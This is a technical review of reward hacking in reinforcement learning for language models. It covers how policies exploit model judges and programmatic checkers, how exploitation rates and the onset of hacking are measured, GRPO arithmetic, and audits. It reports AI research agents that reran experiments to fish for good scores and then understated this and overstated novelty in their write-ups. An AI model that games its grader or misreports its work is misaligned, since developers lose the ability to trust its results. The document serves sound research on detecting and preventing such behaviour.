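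ADAPRA has the most independent measure of success because Kaggle's programs score the submissions on data unavailable to both the agent and the reviewer. But the agent's parameters never changed, so it could not learn what the reviewer fails to detect.

Naik and colleagues suggest training an agent on the reviewer's feedback. This would be expensive, since the reviewer already accounts for 75% of the cost of a run on the harder tasks, and GRPO would need it to review several rollouts per task. The reviewer's criteria also change, so if it added one after scoring half of a group's rollouts, the other half would face a stricter test. A trainer would have to fix the criteria before scoring each group or apply every new one to all the rollouts.

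## Which component does a model in training learn to exploit?

In the few published cases where a policy gamed a reward that combined a programmatic checker with a model judge, it exploited the judge. But policies trained on checkers alone have exploited those too. Recent experiments suggest that the type of grader matters less than how easily the policy can find the grader's mistakes.

### Why training finds errors that a fixed test misses

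A fixed test measures how often a grader is wrong on one set of responses, but during training the responses shift toward whatever the grader rewards. Suppose one rollout in a thousand consists of an empty stock phrase that the judge always accepts. On a fixed test, this flaw adds only 0.1 percentage points to the judge's error rate. But if the phrase appears in a group of eight rollouts where the other seven fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. The policy then produces the phrase slightly more often and gets more reward for it. Eventually, the phrase may make up nearly all the responses the judge grades.

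*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates the share p of the policy's outputs that a grader accepts from the share q of accepted outputs that are exploits. The true success rate is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the true success rate falls from 45% to 40%, although the average reward rises by more than half. In the paper's training runs, correctness on average fell throughout the recorded period when half of the accepted outputs were exploits at the start, and rose throughout when only a tenth were.

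Accuracy on a fixed test can therefore be a poor guide to how well a grader will work in training. Plesner and colleagues compared judges by F1, which combines precision and recall, using stronger judges as the reference. On difficult HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both scored about 0.76. Training with Gemma produced one of the best policies in the experiment, but training with Qwen made the policy worse.

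### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how undeserved credit builds up during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, and the whole reward came from a judge applying a rubric. In each field they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses but did not influence training.

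Every 25 steps, the team compared the verdicts on 300 test questions with those from the previous checkpoint. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but didn't before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three reference judges reject:

Exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and J is 1 if the panel rejects it unanimously. If the judge newly credits all three criteria of the half-life rubric, worth 4, 4 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects one of the 4-point criteria, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because one dissenting panel member is enough to keep a credit from counting as rejected.

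| Judge and field | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | stayed at 19–28% |

The starting rate of 39% isn't directly comparable to the error rate of 10.3% because the two have different denominators. The 10.3% is a share of all criteria, most of which the untrained model doesn't meet, while the 39% is a share of the criteria the judge credits. Suppose the panel accepts 30 criteria out of 100, and the judge misses 7 of those and wrongly accepts 10 others. The judge then credits 33 criteria, almost a third of them wrongly, before the policy has learned anything.

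Part of the later rise may also be mechanical. Once a policy stops improving, few of its new credits are genuine, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of them. But the reward curves also point to exploitation. With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36.

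Results were similar on HealthBench, with another model as grader. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak judge's policy lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their figures is 19%. The weak judge's policy still scored higher than before training on both rubric-based measures, although judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

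Larger policies had the same problem. With 14 or 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each setup had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The reward included no programmatic check, so the experiment can't show whether the policy would have learned to exploit one sooner.

### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

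Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 incorrect credits in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. The table applies the types to the half-life task.

| Failure | Share | Example criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Lists the discarded readings and justifies each | Lists all three and gives no reasons |
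| The judge treats something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | States that the detector also records background radiation | Adds a constant to the fitted curve without saying what it represents |
| The judge matches the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | Explains that random variation in the counts limits the precision | Remarks that all measurements have some uncertainty |

The grading instructions told the judge to accept a compound criterion only if the response met every part. Overlooking a required part still accounted for 32.9% of the incorrect credits, so a clearer instruction would probably not help much. Splitting the criterion into separate checks might help. In the half-life task, the judge could assess each discarded reading separately, and a program could confirm that the response lists the same readings that the script drops. Splitting is less likely to help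 when the judge gives credit just because the response addresses the criterion's topic.

The weak judge gave about seven times as much incorrect credit as the strong one, but the mix of failures was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more and more of the half-complete, roughly relevant material that had misled the judge from the start, and doesn't seem to have found a single clever trick. Such material is harder to notice than gibberish because each response looks like an ordinary attempt.

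### Biases planted in a judge

A real judge has many biases, and nobody knows exactly how good each response is, so it is hard to trace an exploit to its cause. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by planting one known bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b

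The first term on the right is an ordinary rubric score. A second judge sets b to 1 if it detects a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus is α, which was 0.5 in the main runs. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction-following and medical prompts, and logged the two terms separately.

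The team dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures each passed a threshold: the average gap between the biased and unbiased rewards, and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature. These measures overlap a good deal because the gap equals α times the share of all outputs that earn the bonus. When α is 0.5, for example, a gap of 0.2 means that 40% of outputs earn it. To avoid depending on one arbitrary choice, the team tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common starting step.

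| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in outputs that did the task well than in the others, and below 1 if it was less common. Features that were more common in good outputs tended to take over sooner, probably because GRPO reinforces the whole output, so a harmless feature of good answers spreads along with them until the bonus starts to dominate. This pattern is based on six runs of one small model.

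No hacking appeared in the other two runs, which rewarded blessings in instruction-following and the layout in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely to learn to exploit the bonus.

Once hacking began, every feature except the layout spread quickly. The layout was also the hardest to produce. When asked directly, the untrained model produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three. Changing α between 0.3 and 1.0 didn't change the order in which the policy found the features. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whatever the size of the bonus. This resembles the result for the length reward in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where cutting the weight also had surprisingly little effect.

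The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training, while ordinary training raised the score to 47.4. But a planted bonus is more dependable than most of the biases judges have naturally, so policies may take longer to find those.

### Finding the start of hacking in the logs

In practice, a developer has no unbiased score to compare with. Wang and colleagues therefore built a detector that works from ordinary training logs, which contain the step, prompt, output, total score and rubric. The detector is a language model with tools for reading the log and running code. It compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, counts how often that shortcut appears across the log, and narrows down the step at which its use began to rise sharply.

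Over the six runs with hacking, the best version missed the reference step by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, missed by 33 to 70 steps depending on the underlying model. Monitors that read the outputs one step at a time found no hacking in three of the runs, probably because a single answer containing self-praise doesn't look suspicious unless one knows that earlier answers had none.

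Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms. The planted features are also easy to count once somebody has guessed them. A gradual drift toward half-met criteria, as in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, would be much harder to find this way.

### How checkers get exploited

Checkers' weaknesses usually come from what the developer left out. *What Broke & Why* describes a parser that uses the last number in a response when it can't find a marked final answer. The parser extracts something from nearly every response, which looks like a success, but the result is often an intermediate value. The book recommends giving no credit to responses without a marked final answer. For programming tasks, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns about checkers that run only the visible tests or accept printed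 output as proof, since both can reward code that doesn't do the job.

Adding a programmatic check can increase reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones. When a program scored only the form of the outcome, in a way that favored refusals, a large vision-language model serving as the reference judge classed 42.6% of the smallest policy's responses as hacking. Matching keywords from a reference answer lowered this to 25.5%. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence then raised it to 27.7%, because a response could pass by naming objects without using the image properly. The added check raised hacking by 2 to 3 percentage points at all four model sizes.

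Using a model to judge visual evidence had the opposite effect, lowering hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the grader's reliability explains the difference. But they tested this judge on questions about charts, a different task with much less hacking to begin with. They also used the same model for the training verdicts and the evaluation, so a policy trained to satisfy that model would probably look better in the evaluation.

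*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, citing the facts that mattered. Because the system's rules are fully known, a program can determine exactly which facts mattered and compute the true quality of every explanation. The team trained the model with this exact reward and with several flawed versions of it. Quality was 0.731 before training and averaged 0.871 after training with the exact reward.

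One flawed program rewarded an explanation if the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, and didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite nearly everything. The program's score reached 0.940 while the true quality fell to 0.667. Another program, which rewarded including relevant facts but also didn't penalize irrelevant ones, gave a score of 0.974 when the true quality was 0.692. With Claude Haiku as judge, the true quality rose to 0.865, almost the same as with the exact reward.

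The experiment compares a good definition of the reward with two bad ones more than it compares a judge with a checker, so it doesn't show that judges are safer than programs. Claude Haiku only identified which facts the explanation cited, and code then applied the correct formula, including the penalty for irrelevant facts. The two programs also read the citations correctly, but they applied a faulty formula. Only one training run used the judge. When the team repeated the experiment with other software and models, the first flawed program again did harm, but much less.

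Guessable answers cause a different problem. One of the flawed rewards checked only whether the explanation named the right decision, "allow" or "block". The policy almost always did, so in 137 of 150 steps every rollout in the group got the same reward and the policy learned nothing from those steps. The true quality of its reasons drifted down to 0.714, but the reward did not reflect the decline.

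### What happens in a mixed reward

Direct comparisons are scarce. An experiment to find out which component the model exploits first would have to combine a checker and a judge in one reward, log their scores separately, and test both against an independent standard during training. CHERRL logs its two terms separately, but both come from judges. Most work on hybrid rewards reports only the total reward and a benchmark score, which can show that something went wrong but not in which component.

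The clearest case comes from *Gaia2* (2026), an AI agent benchmark whose grader combines fixed checks with a model judge for the parts that need interpretation. When the developers used the grader as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complicated text resembling code, which led the judge to accept wrong actions. The exploit appeared in search tasks, where success requires only one action that changes anything, so a single wrong verdict may have been enough to earn the reward. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a general style check, also graded by the judge.

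The model in training also learned to exploit the answer matcher that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, which had a similar role. The matcher graded only the answers the checker had rejected, which were the ones most likely to fool it, so the checker's high precision did not protect it. SMITH's collapse may be a third case, if its developers are right that the judge's preference for helper functions caused it.

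The programmatic checks can also be the weaker part. In the audit of RLR3, which used a fixed set of responses, criteria checked by code wrongly gave credit to adversarial responses more often than criteria scored by the judge.

A developer could get better evidence by calculating an exploitation rate for each component. In the half-life task, the panel would review newly credited rubric criteria. The developer would also run each script that newly passed the numerical check on counts simulated with a different half-life, to see whether it recovered that value. If a growing share of these scripts failed, the policy would be exploiting the checker, even if the judge's scores were still sound.

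### What decides which error comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that a judge's error rate is only half of the answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with a judge as the only source of reward, and followed 14 kinds of empty answer. Before training, they calculated each kind's exposure:

Exposure = N × p̂ × FPR

A flaw in the judge yields about N × p̂ × FPR undeserved rewards per training step, where N is the number of rollouts per step, p̂ is how often the starting policy writes a given kind of bad answer, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 rollouts per step, an answer that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. An answer that the policy writes 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The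 policy should therefore find the first flaw sooner, even though the second looks worse on a test of the judge.

Hacking occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first answer to take over had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that answer in 6 runs, and the policy's own tendencies did so in 2. The result also helps explain why Huang and colleagues had trouble with their more accurate matcher. That matcher accepted two common kinds of empty answer on more than 60% of problems, while the model it was based on accepted them on 13% and 37%. Lyu and colleagues saw hacking on hard problems in all three runs with the fine-tuned matcher and in one of three with the original.

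All the hacking occurred on hard problems, where few rollouts in a group receive any reward and an accepted exploit gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. This complicates hybrid rewards, because developers also most want the judge's signal on hard problems.

The policy almost never wrote empty answers on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the team first fine-tuned it to produce them. Without this fine-tuning, no hacking appeared within 300 training steps. The experiment is good evidence about which flaw a policy finds first, but it doesn't show how often policies find them unaided.

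The same reasoning should apply to checkers. A tolerance that is too loose has high exposure because policies often write near misses. This fits Egashira and colleagues' observation that their policy quickly exploited such a tolerance. If only a strange input can trigger a bug, the policy may never find it during the run. It may also matter whether one trick works on many prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) keeps the false positive rate fixed, varies how many prompts share the same wrongly accepted answer, and finds that sharing can either suppress or amplify hacking.

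In a mixed reward, the size of the payoff has to enter the calculation too. Suppose 5% of half-life rollouts quote the textbook value without fitting anything, and the checker always accepts it. Suppose also that 40% contain an empty but confident paragraph about background radiation, for which the judge wrongly gives 4 of the 10 rubric points 30% of the time. With weights of 0.3 for the checker and 0.7 for the judge, the average undeserved reward per rollout is

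- textbook value: 0.05 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.015
- empty paragraph: 0.40 × 0.30 × (0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.034

The judge's mistake adds more reward, although the checker is wrong every time the textbook trick appears. A hard gate reverses the order. With a judge score of 0.9, the textbook trick is worth 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The paragraph adds reward only in rollouts that pass the check, and if a fifth of them do, its value drops to about 0.01.

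This calculation is rough, because GRPO's advantages depend on the rest of the group and CHERRL's results suggest that the size of the reward from an exploit matters less than how easily the policy can reach it. Still, the calculation suggests that the formula for combining the scores affects which component the policy learns to exploit.

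## Do errors move to the parts that no one checks?

Even when the checker and judge are both accurate, a reward usually leaves some of the response ungraded. For example, the half-life rubric covers the decay model, the outliers and the conclusion, but not whether the response describes the detector correctly. A common worry is that training moves errors into the ungraded parts. This can mean three different things, and each needs its own measurement.

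| Claim | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parts contain more errors | An independent grader applies one standard to every part of the same responses |
| Unchecked parts get worse during training | The same grader compares responses to the same prompts before and after training |
| They get worse because the reward covers other parts | Two training runs differ only in the reward |

Suppose a developer trains on the half-life task with the checker alone. Before training, 30% of the half-lives are wrong and 40% of responses mishandle the outliers. After training, only 10% of the half-lives are wrong, but 40% of responses still mishandle the outliers. The policy handles outliers exactly as well as before, though mistakes seem to have moved there because outliers now account for 80% of them instead of 57%. If the outlier error rate had risen to 50%, the unchecked part would have got worse.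 To attribute that rise to the reward, the developer would still need a comparison, such as a run with random rewards, because any long training run can change how a model writes.

### The economic argument

Economists have a standard model of this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills that the tests measure and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

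A small version of the model has one worker and two tasks. The worker puts effort t₁ into a task that the employer can measure and t₂ into one that the employer can't. The employer pays a bonus of α per unit of t₁, and the worker chooses both efforts to maximize αt₁ − C, where C is the personal cost of the work. Let

C = ½(t₁ − 1)² + ½(t₂ − 1)² + c(t₁ − 1)(t₂ − 1)

This cost is lowest at one unit of each effort, so the worker does that much without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that people do some work without incentive pay. The constant c, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If it is positive, effort on one task makes extra effort on the other more costly, so the tasks compete. If it is negative, they support each other. The worker's best choice is

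t₁ = 1 + α / (1 − c²)

t₂ = 1 − cα / (1 − c²)

The table gives t₁ and t₂ for three bonuses.

| Bonus | Tasks compete (c = 0.5) | Independent (c = 0) | Tasks support each other (c = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 and 0.8 | 1.3 and 1.0 | 1.4 and 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 and 0.6 | 1.6 and 1.0 | 1.8 and 1.4 |

A larger bonus always raises effort on the measured task. It lowers effort on the other task only if the two compete.

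The best bonus therefore depends on the unmeasured task too. If a unit of effort is worth b₁ on the measured task and b₂ on the other, and the measurement has no noise, the best bonus is b₁ − cb₂. If b₁ and b₂ are both 1, the best bonus is 0.5 when the tasks compete (c = 0.5) and 1.5 when they support each other (c = −0.5). Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage with no bonus can be best if the worker cares only about total effort and the employer gets nothing of value unless the worker also does the unmeasured task.

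### Does a language model have effort to divide?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI by treating the model as the party that optimizes. The analogy is imperfect because effort is a burden to a worker, who chooses where to direct it, while a policy has no such burden and the trainer's optimizer makes the changes. Some resources are still scarce, however. Under a limit of 4,000 tokens, a longer calculation leaves less room to explain it. Other parts of a response can improve together, as when a careful fit helps with both the number and the conclusion.

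For a language model, the counterpart of c may be a correlation. GRPO reinforces whole rollouts, so whatever accompanies a correct number becomes more likely too. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηr), where r is its reward and η a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The average quality u of the unchecked part initially changes at the rate

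dE[u]/dη = Cov(u, r)

In the group of four half-life rollouts, the checker's scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the judge's scores of 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 measure the true quality of the analysis, their covariance with the checker's scores is +0.025, so training on the checker's scores alone would slightly improve the analysis. If rollout A had scored 0.1 instead of 0.4, the covariance would be −0.0125 and the analysis would get slightly worse. The covariance is only a rough guide, because real updates change parameters that all responses share. A developer could still estimate it before training by grading a sample of responses.

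The economists' advice to lower the bonus doesn't apply directly here. If the checker is the only source of reward, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any change in the checker's weight.

### Judges with and without the rubric

The best-known before-and-after measurement comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose training runs with weak and strong judges also supplied the exploitation rates. Their three reference judges compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model's answers. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

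The table shows the ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column gives the change on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
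| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The training rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

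Factual correctness apparently fell because the policy made more claims, not because individual claims became less reliable. The rating scale counts false claims, with 7 for none and 1 for five or more, so a longer answer scores lower even if the same share of its claims is false. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared different stages of training on the same prompt, answers with higher rubric scores contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.18), but the share of claims that were false was essentially unrelated to the score (−0.03). The extra false claims still make the answer worse for a patient who reads it.

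The increase in false claims is visible among answers to the same prompt, but pooling all the prompts hides it because hard questions tend to have both lower rubric scores and more errors.

The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either, because they were instructed to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This probably accounts for some of the preference for the original model. All three judges agreed on the direction of the changes, but they are language models and may share biases.

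Mahmoud and colleagues call the link to the rubrics correlational. They never trained a policy on rubrics with more criteria about errors, and they ran each setup only once. They suggest that the declines on HealthBench were smaller because its rubrics are better balanced, but they didn't use those rubrics to train the policy or guide these ratings. The smaller declines must have another cause, perhaps the prompts, on which answers grew by a factor of only 1.7.

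Their runs do isolate the quality of the training judge as one cause. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

### Does the reward cause the decline?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a test of the third claim. Its policies covered more of their rubrics as training went on, but their answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training. Changing how the reward combined the criteria, while keeping their wording fixed, shifted the decline in medicine and dialogue, and partly in science. Changing the judge, the weights or the data did not shift it. The result for the judge doesn't fit well with Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, where a stronger judge had a large effect, although the two papers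 measure quality differently.

A weighted sum scores each criterion separately, which may explain the result. In the half-life task, no criterion covers how the parts of a response fit together, so a response can earn 4 points for a suitable decay model and 2 more for a conclusion even if it later discusses the sample as though it had fitted a different model.

A part can also get worse even when the rubric covers it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) divided rubrics into dimensions of quality and found that some dimension scores fell steadily while the total rose. Policies favored the dimensions with the most criteria. In the half-life task, a rubric with five criteria about the fit and one about the outliers could have this effect, even if the developer considered the two equally important. A developer who looks only at the total would miss the decline.

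### Right answers with unsound reasoning

When a checker grades only the final answer, the reasoning goes unchecked. In the experiment on re-ranking correct responses, Jia and colleagues also tracked a policy trained on answers alone. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted their answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. The share that were both correct and consistent peaked at about 51% within the first 30 steps and ended at 47%, so stopping early would have produced more reliable reasoning than training to the end. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, showed a similar drift.

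An earlier experiment, *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether rewarding the reasoning helps. The model attempted each problem eight times. If more than three attempts reached the right answer, another language model extracted the steps that the correct attempts shared to form a rubric. About two-thirds of the training problems got a rubric, with an average of 3.5 criteria. The reward was a weighted sum of the answer check and the share of criteria met. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

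| Reward | Correct | Correct and consistent | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 47.1% | 6.7% |
| Answer and judge, no rubric | 53.1% | 49.4% | 3.7% |
| Answer and judge with rubric | 55.3% | 53.2% | 2.0% |

When the reward depended only on the answer, the share of right answers that contradicted their reasoning rose from about 8% to 12%. The share was about 7% with a judge but no rubric, and about 4% with a judge and a rubric. The judge made each training step about 40% slower.

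These experiments support the second claim and show that the choice of reward affects the outcome, but they don't show how much the reasoning would drift under random rewards. The evaluating judge also checks only whether the conclusion of the reasoning contradicts the final answer, not whether the reasoning is sound, so an argument that is wrong throughout can pass if it ends at the stated number. The rubrics may also miss flawed reasoning, because a mistake that most successful attempts share could become a criterion.

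Arunkumar and colleagues ran an access-control experiment in which a program measured the quality of the reasons exactly. Rewarding only the decision made the reasons slightly worse, while rewarding the reasons improved them.

### Research reports

There seems to be no comparable before-and-after measurement for scientific reports. Studies of finished work support at most the first claim. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors graded the output. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the questions. Engineering is easier to check than an answer to an open question, but it may also be easier to do, so the gap may have nothing to do with checking.

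A write-up can also mislead when the numbers behind it are real. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better training method. Both reran nearly identical experiments, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the metrics, and Sol's didn't mention its own. Both write-ups also overstated how novel their methods were.

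Selecting the best run can make a useless method look successful. If runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the mean. A program can catch this by repeating the chosen method with fresh random seeds, and it can count the runs in the log. Someone still has to decide whether the write-up discloses those runs fairly.

Owen and Bye call the reruns likely reward hacking, but leave open whether the models were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently. They observed finished models at one point in time, so they can't tell whether training made the write-ups less honest, or which rewards might have done so.

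### Penalties for unsupported claims

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes penalizing false or needless claims by adding precision to the training objective. It assesses answers on how much of the rubric they cover, whether their claims are correct, and whether every part is necessary.

A policy can reduce a penalty on the share of false claims by adding true but trivial statements. Suppose one half-life report makes 10 claims, of which 1 is false, and another makes 30, of which 6 are false. The shares are 10% and 20%, but the second report can match the first by adding 30 trivial true statements, since 6 false claims out of 60 is also 10%. A penalty on the number of false claims prevents this, but it can push the policy toward saying very little. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the share of false claims was unrelated to the rubric score, so penalizing the share would probably have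 done little to stop the growth in errors, which a test of necessity addresses more directly.

Another option is to require the judge to quote evidence whenever it gives credit. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that responses could score higher by claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric. In a second round of grading, the judge was instructed to ignore such claims and quote the text that satisfied each criterion, and scores fell. In the half-life task, the judge would have to quote the sentence that justifies each discarded reading. Code could confirm that the sentence is in the response, but only the judge could assess whether the reason is good.

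### A holistic score beside the rubric

A judge that rates the response as a whole can also notice faults that no criterion mentions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, having the judge score the full list of criteria holistically recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness. Grouping related criteria, so that a response earned credit only by meeting all of them, recovered about a third, so most of the loss remained in both cases.

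Xia and colleagues use a holistic preference score to find dimensions of quality missing from the rubric, then add them. They also compare rollouts separately within each dimension, so that a dimension with many criteria doesn't dominate. They report generally better responses than with a single reward or a plain combination of several rewards.

This fits the economic model, in which an employer can more safely reward one task strongly if they can also measure the tasks that compete with it. But the policy can also exploit a holistic score if it is used in training. The judges who preferred the original medical model could reveal the problem partly because their ratings did not influence training. A developer who adds a holistic judge to the reward should keep a different one for evaluation.

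### Random audits

Checking every claim takes a lot of work, so a developer might check a random sample thoroughly and impose a large penalty for any fault. Rare audits could work in expected-value terms, although *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) argues for frequent ones. Suppose an empty paragraph about background radiation adds 0.28 to the reward, as in the earlier half-life calculation, and an audit always detects it. If 10% of prompts are audited, any penalty above 2.8 means the paragraph lowers the average reward.

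This calculation fails under GRPO, which divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the rollouts in a group include the paragraph and the rollouts are otherwise equal. Those with the paragraph get an advantage of +1 without an audit and −1 with one, whether the penalty is 3 or 300. If the developer audits 10% of groups, the average advantage of rollouts with the paragraph is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so training still makes the paragraph more common. The average turns negative only if the developer audits more than half of the groups. A trainer that skips the division, or divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, preserves the effect of a large penalty.

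An audit should also cover every rollout for the chosen prompt. If all eight rollouts contain the paragraph and the developer penalizes only one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. The advantages add up to zero, so the penalty creates no overall pressure against the paragraph.

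## How closely does each component agree with experts?

The reference judges in most of these experiments were also language models, and they may share mistakes with the judges they check. To find out whether a grader is right, a developer has to compare its verdicts with those of experts. A single agreement rate for the whole grader can be misleading, because high agreement on the checker's easy verdicts can hide poor agreement on the judge's.

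### Testing each part separately

Suppose a developer expands the half-life rubric to ten criteria. Code checks eight of them, and a model judge assesses the other two, which cover the conclusion and the treatment of outliers. Physicists label all ten criteria on 100 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the grader agrees with them on 900 of the 1,000 labels.

| Component | Labels | Agreement | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
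|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 800 | 97% | 1% | 4% | 0.94 |
| Judge | 200 | 62% | 80% | 15% | 0.05 |
| Whole grader | 1,000 | 90% | 16% | 6% | 0.78 |

The judge agreed with the physicists on 62% of its 200 criteria, less than the 65% it would have reached by accepting every one. The physicists found 70 criteria unmet, and the judge accepted 56 of those.

The last column shows Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

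κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides accepted criteria at random but at their usual rates. The physicists accept 65% of the judge's criteria and the judge accepts 83%, so pₑ = 0.65 × 0.83 + 0.35 × 0.17 ≈ 0.60, and κ ≈ 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the developer computes kappa only for the whole grader, the result is a respectable-looking 0.78, which hides the judge's near-chance agreement.

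If the judge's errors are random, meeting a criterion raises the expected reward by about 5% of that criterion's points, because the judge passes 85% of met criteria (its recall) and 80% of unmet ones (its false positive rate). If the two criteria it judges carry half of the rubric's points, almost half of the reward is noise.

The code's 24 mistakes can come from either extraction or comparison, because a language model extracts the values that the code compares. The extractor causes a false positive when it returns the right value for a response that never commits to it, and a false negative when it misses a value that the response states. To separate the two sources, the physicists can copy out the values by hand, and the developer can run the comparison on those. If 19 of the 24 mistakes disappear, the extractor caused those 19, and better comparison rules could fix at most the other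 five.

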